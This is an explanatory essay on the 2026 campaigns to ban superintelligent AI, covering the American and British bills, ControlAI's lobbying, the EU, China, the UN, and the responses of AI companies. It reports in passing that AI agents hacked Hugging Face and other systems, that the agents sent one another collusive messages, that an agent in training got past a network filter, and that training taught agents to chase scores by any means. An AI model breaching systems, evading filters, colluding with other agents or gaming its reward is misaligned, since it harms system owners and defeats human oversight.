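Sanders relied heavily on experts and insiders in his speech. He asked senators not to take his opinion, since he is not an expert, and quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. He also cited Bengio, Musk and Amodei. But he exaggerated when he said "most scientists" believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert did not expect AGI until 2050.

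Sanders then connected this to events voters had noticed. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an outage lasting several days in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. The article does not report that AI caused any of them. Sanders speculated that they could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns". He had stronger evidence on cyberattacks, since he could cite the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had said that November brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

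Sanders drew his political argument from the November midterms. He said that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities, that 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on data centres chose to halt or limit them. But those communities were not voting on superintelligence, and people object to data centres for local reasons. The Los Angeles Times cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A company could satisfy many of those people by building its data centres in a desert and paying for its own electricity.

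HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, citing Axios, reports that support for a ban is growing among progressives. One of them, Abdul El-Sayed, won a Senate seat in Michigan and has supported similar proposals, so Sanders will probably have an ally when he returns in January.

The elections left the main obstacle in place, since Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, far more than any ban could plausibly attract at present. Until he leaves office, the bill can do more to influence the next presidential race than to stop a training run. A candidate who promised to sign it, or to create its Department of Artificial Intelligence, would give the campaign against superintelligence a kind of political support it has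 never had in the United States. Bills like Hawley–Blumenthal or Obernolte–Trahan have better prospects in the meantime, because Trump favours audits and testing in principle and would find them harder to veto.

### Britain's bill and the government's answer

Sobel introduced the bill for a British ban on 8 September. It is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbench MP rather than the government. The House of Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for such bills, and when the time for debate runs out, a single MP can block one by calling "object". The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

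On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government indicated that it would not back a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Burnham has also given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

This is a modest change from the government's earlier position. In December 2025 Narayan wrote in an answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute was building up evidence on the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister told them about a bill to make regulation better for economic growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the government was at least considering targeted rules. A month later, according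 to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), it was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed a "kill switch", a last-resort power for ministers to order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs had supported it. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

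The spokesperson's statement is a good reply to anyone who thinks Britain could stop superintelligence alone, but a weaker reply to the kill switch, which was meant for emergencies. If a rogue system were running in a data centre in Slough, ministers would want the power to shut that data centre down, even if they could do nothing about one in Texas. Clement-Jones argued that the government lacks a clear legal power to order such a shutdown, and the statement did not address this.

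Some parliamentarians are also pressing for a broader law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill, and the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene. Sobel wants Britain to put superintelligence on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A British ban could do little by itself, because the leading American companies train their most advanced models mainly in the United States, so the requirement in Sobel's bill that ministers seek a worldwide ban might matter more than its prison sentences.

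### How ControlAI lobbies, and whom it has persuaded

When ControlAI meets legislators, it explains the risk, asks for a public statement of support, and offers a finished bill to anyone willing to sponsor it. Outside groups often write bills for legislators in Britain and the United States. A finished bill is especially useful to backbench MPs, who have no government lawyers to draft a long criminal statute.

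More than 125 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's campaign. Sobel, who is one of them, describes what they support as "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". Fewer have endorsed a ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill. Parliament has about 1,400 members, so roughly 9% support binding rules through the campaign and 5% support the ban.

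Seventy is a respectable number for a proposal that would have seemed eccentric a few years ago, but it is still far from a majority. Both totals also count peers the same as MPs, even though peers can delay most bills but rarely stop them.

ControlAI's role in the American bill is less clear. Miotti wrote in September that the group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. RedState, relying on posts by a writer named Sayer Ji, presents the Sanders bill as drafted in London. It quotes a TIME article, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), as describing ControlAI as the group that "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". That quotation does not show that ControlAI wrote the American bill.

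The texts of the two bills suggest that ControlAI had some influence on them, but not that they share an author. Both restrict "precursors" of superintelligence, a word ControlAI uses heavily. But the American definition of superintelligence draws more on Hawley and Blumenthal than on ControlAI, and the pause on advanced AI goes against Miotti's advice to leave other AI development alone.

Ji also objects to ControlAI's funding. He points out that its only publicly named funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, led an early funding round for Anthropic and observes that company's board meetings. Voters are entitled to know this, but it is weak evidence that the ban serves Anthropic, because a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably cost the company's shareholders a lot of money.

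Miotti and Sobel both make their case in terms that appeal to nationalists. Sobel told MPs "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Miotti says an international ban would not require "a global regulator", only a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and stop others from building it. His proposal addresses Trump's complaint about globalists but leaves out much of the inspection system that MIRI thinks such a ban would need.

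### The EU, China and the United Nations

The EU has chosen to regulate powerful models instead of banning them. Its AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, but superintelligence is not on the list. European legislators recently added AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the prohibitions, with effect from December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amending law also postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not suggest that the EU is eager to add restrictions, though it has little to do with frontier models, whose separate rules became enforceable in August.

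Chinese officials say that people must stay in control of AI, but they distrust Americans who say so too forcefully. When Amodei published his September essay on pacing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The quotation comes from *AI Bill* (2026) in Stanisland Magazine, a music and culture magazine that is not the best authority on Chinese diplomacy, but it fits what China has said elsewhere. "Confrontation" was probably a response to Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Xi has spoken of AI that will "always remain under human control", but that phrase does not commit China to inspections or limits on training.

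The main speakers at the United Nations in September contradicted one another. The day after Trump's speech, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council about the dangers of the technology their companies build, the Associated Press reported, and other leaders called for a slower race. The General Assembly can only recommend action. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so a binding UN limit on superintelligence would require both to agree, which they have not done.

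### The campaign, the incidents and the insiders

Campaigners, who had been lobbying for years, present the events of September as a success for their arguments, but two other developments may also have contributed. AI agents from several companies broke into other people's systems over the summer, and around the same time employees of AI companies began to warn publicly that their work might kill everyone.

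Lobbying and debate in the House of Lords clearly began before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 January 2026, peers debated the extinction risk from superintelligence at the request of Lord Fairfax, who feared that the world might have only about five years to act (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later they discussed treaties. One peer recalled that in the 1980s Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before scientists were able to reach it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). That limit became law and remained the standard for decades, so it is a good precedent for setting a rule in advance. A version of ControlAI's bill was apparently online by May.

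The incidents changed how sponsors argued for their bills. Sanders's office wrote that his bill "addresses these recent events", and quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Sanders had wanted to stop the construction of data centres in March, and by September he wanted to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) also places Sobel's bill in the context of the summer's breaches.

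The insiders' effect is clearest in the dates. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed that the danger was real and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham for a ban. Miotti credits Coxon with having "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up", which is useful evidence because he would have every reason to credit ControlAI instead. But the response also depended on someone having the letter and the bill ready and knowing whom to ask for signatures.

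ControlAI does not list Australia among the countries where it has briefed legislators, yet the Australian government promised a regulator and compulsory reporting within two months of disclosing the Medicare breach. Britain, which had years of lobbying and no known breach of that kind, has produced a bill for a ban but no government legislation. This suggests that a domestic incident does more than lobbying to make a government act, while lobbying has more influence on whether anyone calls for a ban. The evidence is weak because it covers only two countries, and other safety groups may well have lobbied in Australia. Britain's shift may also be partly due to its change of prime minister in 2026.

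Better evidence could help separate the effect of ControlAI's briefings from that of the attack on Hugging Face. ControlAI could publish the date each parliamentarian signed, which would show how many did so before July. British ministers already have to disclose their meetings with outside groups. Researchers could also compare legislators whom ControlAI had briefed before the attack with similar ones it had not yet reached. If both groups came to support a ban equally often afterwards, the briefings probably made little difference. The comparison would be fair only if ControlAI had not started with the politicians most likely to agree, though lobbyists have good reason to do so. Canada and Germany may provide a cleaner test, since ControlAI has been active in both.

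## How AI companies have responded

In 2023, AI companies ignored the campaigners' first request to stop. By late 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were making some of the campaigners' arguments. Both companies had also paused parts of their training, but neither had agreed to stop building more capable AI.

People in the industry hold four main positions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI accept that the danger is real but want development to continue more slowly. More than 1,200 employees of several companies have signed a letter asking governments to prepare the means for a deliberate slowdown. A few employees support a ban. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has rejected an industry-wide slowdown. The positions overlap, and Amodei also signed the employees' letter.

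### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In his September essay, he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few of the industry's warnings are this specific, and it should be clear by September 2027 whether he was too pessimistic.

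Altman changed his tone after the same attack. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". This is close to the campaigners' argument that society is unprepared. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

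Elon Musk endorsed the essay with the words "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little about self-improvement inside the companies.

Amodei explains his decision to build a technology he fears by describing a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, attracts good employees because of it, and so pressures rivals to copy it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

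Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best company's safety is far from adequate. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators supports Amodei's account, but companies can just as easily follow each other in weakening their safety commitments.

### The employees' letter

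The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

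Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. OpenAI did so cautiously, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment Anca Dragan, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz noted that employees of Musk's xAI were conspicuously missing.

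He also reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Four per cent is a small minority, but the count covers only the first day, and the LinkedIn totals include people in sales, law and other jobs far from research. The differences between the companies are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's employees may know something alarming, or the company may attract people who were already worried. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them, 267, signed anonymously, even though their request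 was moderate and some of their bosses had signed it.

Those of them who left comments agree on little beyond that request. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao believes that companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown for people to survive. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, pointed out that competition law may be an obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever".

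Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter was too mild. Its first sentence says that AI could help create a better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz shares much of his worry but defends the wording, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. He is probably right, but this also means that campaigners can't count the 1,200 signatories as supporters of a pause, let alone a ban.

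Far fewer current employees publicly support a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and several others endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in September. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote under the July letter that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and should prepare for both. He wanted a ban to be an option but did not call for one, so he falls somewhere between the two groups.

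### Meta's two voices

In mid-September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its model Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He seems to think each company can decide for itself when to wait. But a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is the problem the employees' letter describes.

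Two months later his own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded far more alarmed. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote on X on 22 November, and how people act over the next year "will have great consequence on what future world we live in". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang also criticised colleagues in the industry for "lazy" thinking, writing that they assume superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

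Wang's alarm depends on the bold premise that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced the proof two days earlier, after working with Claude. It had passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly considered it almost certainly valid, according to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI would soon automate that research. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and a proof is weak evidence that AI can judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, the part of AI research where agents have been weakest.

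Wang called for "meaningfully different actions" from the industry's "default path" without saying what they were. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian proposes immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China to make the halt international.

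Wang answered some of this the next day in a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He cited the months-long delay of Muse and the White House accord, and said Zuckerberg had called on all companies, Meta included, to use "the vast majority" of their computing power for customers instead of recursive self-improvement. This is at least a definite idea, and it resembles the minimum shares proposed by the AI Futures Project, but Wang gave no figure and no way to check compliance. The idea would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve and has trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in building the strongest models.

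### Promises withdrawn and work paused

For years Anthropic's best-known safety commitment was a promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company reasoned that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

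Max Tegmark of FLI blames the companies for that situation. In an interview reported in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would have bound their rivals too. Congress might not have passed one, but if Anthropic cites the lack of a law as a reason for dropping its promise, it invites questions about what it did to get one.

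Within six months of withdrawing or weakening such promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing work anyway. The table lists what each stopped.

| Step | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some frontier training, including some of GPT-6 Astra's | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning runs | Longer; the main run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date announced |
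| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability | No end date given at the time |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
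| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Both companies suspected that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, had taught their agents to pursue a score by any means. Newspapers tended to make the summer pauses sound larger than they were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models. According to Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had paused only "higher-risk" practice environments, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it told the public. Reports that Anthropic had resumed testing are compatible with reports that it had not, because its internal hacking tests were running again but the outside ones were not.

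OpenAI's pause was also partial. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. On 7 August it slowed Astra's development because of the model's hacking ability. This may have been the first time a leading company slowed a model's development for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the slowdown.

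OpenAI's second pause sounded broader. In late September, after an agent in training had got past a network filter, the company said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. Days later it halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably resumed much of the work by then. Shelving a finished flagship model is a real sacrifice, but customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned.

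Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks is different because no incident forced it. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It has moved dozens of employees to security and alignment and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

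The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If it made no progress for six weeks of a year and kept that pace for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before over the whole year. The actual loss is smaller because its researchers are continuing to work with existing models.

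Google's leaders also support pacing, but the company launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". He apparently meant this as good news.

OpenAI built Astra in its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The companies have not slowed their fundraising either. Musk's xAI raised $20 billion, partly for more infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share sale on record. That money can also pay for safety work, but investors expect it to produce stronger models.

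These pauses show that companies can stop dangerous work at short notice, which campaigners could cite against anyone who calls a pause impossible. They also show why campaigners distrust voluntary action, since each company decided what to stop, for how long and what counted as fixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

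### Election money, lobbying and subpoenas

People in the industry have spent far more on elections than the campaigners have. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation of AI, started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds and promised tens of millions of dollars for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. FLI's national advertising campaign, by comparison, was capped at $8 million.

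Brockman later signed OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. He could argue that wanting a limit on superintelligence is compatible with the fund's opposition to state laws, because the fund wants one national set of rules instead of fifty. That defense would be more convincing if the fund had campaigned as hard for a strong national law as it has against state laws.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, has criticized Anthropic's lobbying. He admires Amodei's November essay but says that Anthropic has supported "exactly one federal bill". He describes it as an industry draft, circulated in October, that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. According to Bullock, the company says the bill was a mistake, an explanation he does not find plausible. Common Dreams also reports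 that he proposes writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic backed California's law on frontier AI in 2025, so its record in the states is better than Bullock's description of its work in Washington suggests.

In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Musk over its conversion into a more conventional company, OpenAI also sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups, including FLI, Ekō and the youth organisation Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a demand that covered private messages about California's AI bill. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

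Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, called the company's subpoenas a normal part of litigation. He said several groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring soon after Musk did, and that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

OpenAI had some basis for its question in FLI's case, since Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. But messages about a state safety bill seem to have little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and a small nonprofit may have to spend much of its budget answering a subpoena that costs OpenAI almost nothing. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

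### Whether the warnings are self-serving

A company that warns its product might overthrow humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic published its September essay while it was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he argues that the industry should not regulate itself. His suspicion leads him to favour public regulation rather than dismiss the danger.

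Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules for frontier companies would favor those that can afford many lawyers. He expects these companies to help write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Chinese state media have similarly described pacing AI development as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

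Some of this criticism doesn't fit the actual proposals. Amodei's requirements would not apply to a company that makes video tools but doesn't train frontier models. His waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, and rivals further behind could use the time to catch up. That makes it an unlikely starting point for a company seeking protection from competitors.

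Le Pogam has a better case on testing and outside evaluators, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If these costs came to $50 million a year, they would equal about 0.06% of what Anthropic raised in November but could bankrupt a start-up trying to build its first frontier model. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or charging companies in proportion to revenue. The costs don't justify exempting small companies from safety rules, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on how much money its owner has.

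The charge that the delay was for publicity is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading proves little and the shares might have risen for other reasons. If a reputation for caution helps a company sell shares and recruit staff, announcing a delay hurts it less than it seems to.

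Still, marketing doesn't explain all of the executives' warnings well. Sanders has quoted Amodei and Musk in support of restrictions that would outlaw the products their companies hope to build, an outcome a marketing campaign would try to avoid. A company that only wanted to look powerful could boast like Kilpatrick without asking for regulation.

### Present harms

Another criticism is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from what AI already does. Governments and companies can use existing systems for mass surveillance, manipulation, automated warfare and monitoring people at work. None of these uses requires AI smarter than a person, and the people they harm need help now. The criticism applies especially to AI companies, because their executives would probably rather discuss hypothetical future systems than lawsuits over what their chatbots have told teenagers.

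The claim that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms is partly about psychology, and researchers have tested that part. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and most remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

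The experiments measured what people thought just after reading, not how legislators spend their time. A committee that holds hearings on extinction may hold fewer on workplace surveillance. In practice, though, the causes of preventing extinction and reducing present harms have often helped each other. Most of the principles in FLI's Pro-Human declaration concern present harms. Tegmark told Axios that evidence of chatbots harming children had created a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" for testing models before release, which he hoped would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". A regulator set up to protect teenagers could later test models for loss of control.

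The conflict is more serious when a policy addresses only one kind of harm. A ban on superintelligence would not help a worker whose employer already tracks her keystrokes, because every existing surveillance system would keep running. She could fairly ask why the ban should come first, and campaigners can answer that extinction would be worse.

### What the warnings are worth as evidence

Campaigners often quote AI developers' warnings, which seem like strong evidence because they come from people who have seen the unreleased models and give these warnings despite profiting from selling them. The evidence is weaker if a developer would be likely to give the same warning even if it were false.

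Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of worry than any essay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that fully automated AI research is close. If executives would say it is close 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, because the claim is good publicity, then hearing it should raise her estimate only to about 27%. If a company would give up something valuable 30% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, then seeing it do so should raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%.

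Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before all his shares had vested, NDTV reported, which suggests that he was sincere. But the leading companies have tens of thousands of employees, and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. The number of insiders who speak up may also understate how many are worried, because some may be afraid to speak, particularly if it could cost them money. In 2024, Time reported that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked their companies to stop using agreements that prevented them from criticising the companies over risks.

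Developers know much more about some parts of the campaigners' claim than about others. They can see how much research AI does in their own laboratories and how often their safeguards fail, and outside investigators have confirmed much of what developers say about both. Their warnings therefore deserve weight as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and that companies are not ready to control much stronger systems. They have no comparable knowledge of how prepared hospitals or legislatures are. Their guesses about whether superintelligence would escape control are better informed than most people's, but nobody has observed such a system, and people who already thought it extremely dangerous were especially likely to join a company like Anthropic.

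Warnings from people at AI companies are weaker evidence for a ban than for the danger itself. Amodei has seen more of the technology than almost any campaigner, and he thinks stopping would be a mistake. Campaigners who trust him on the danger need a reason to distrust him on the remedy. They have a fairly good one, since a ban would end his business and he has no special expertise in treaties or Chinese politics. But the same standard applies to an OpenAI employee who supports a ban, who learns a lot about the models from his job but very little about whether China would honor an agreement.
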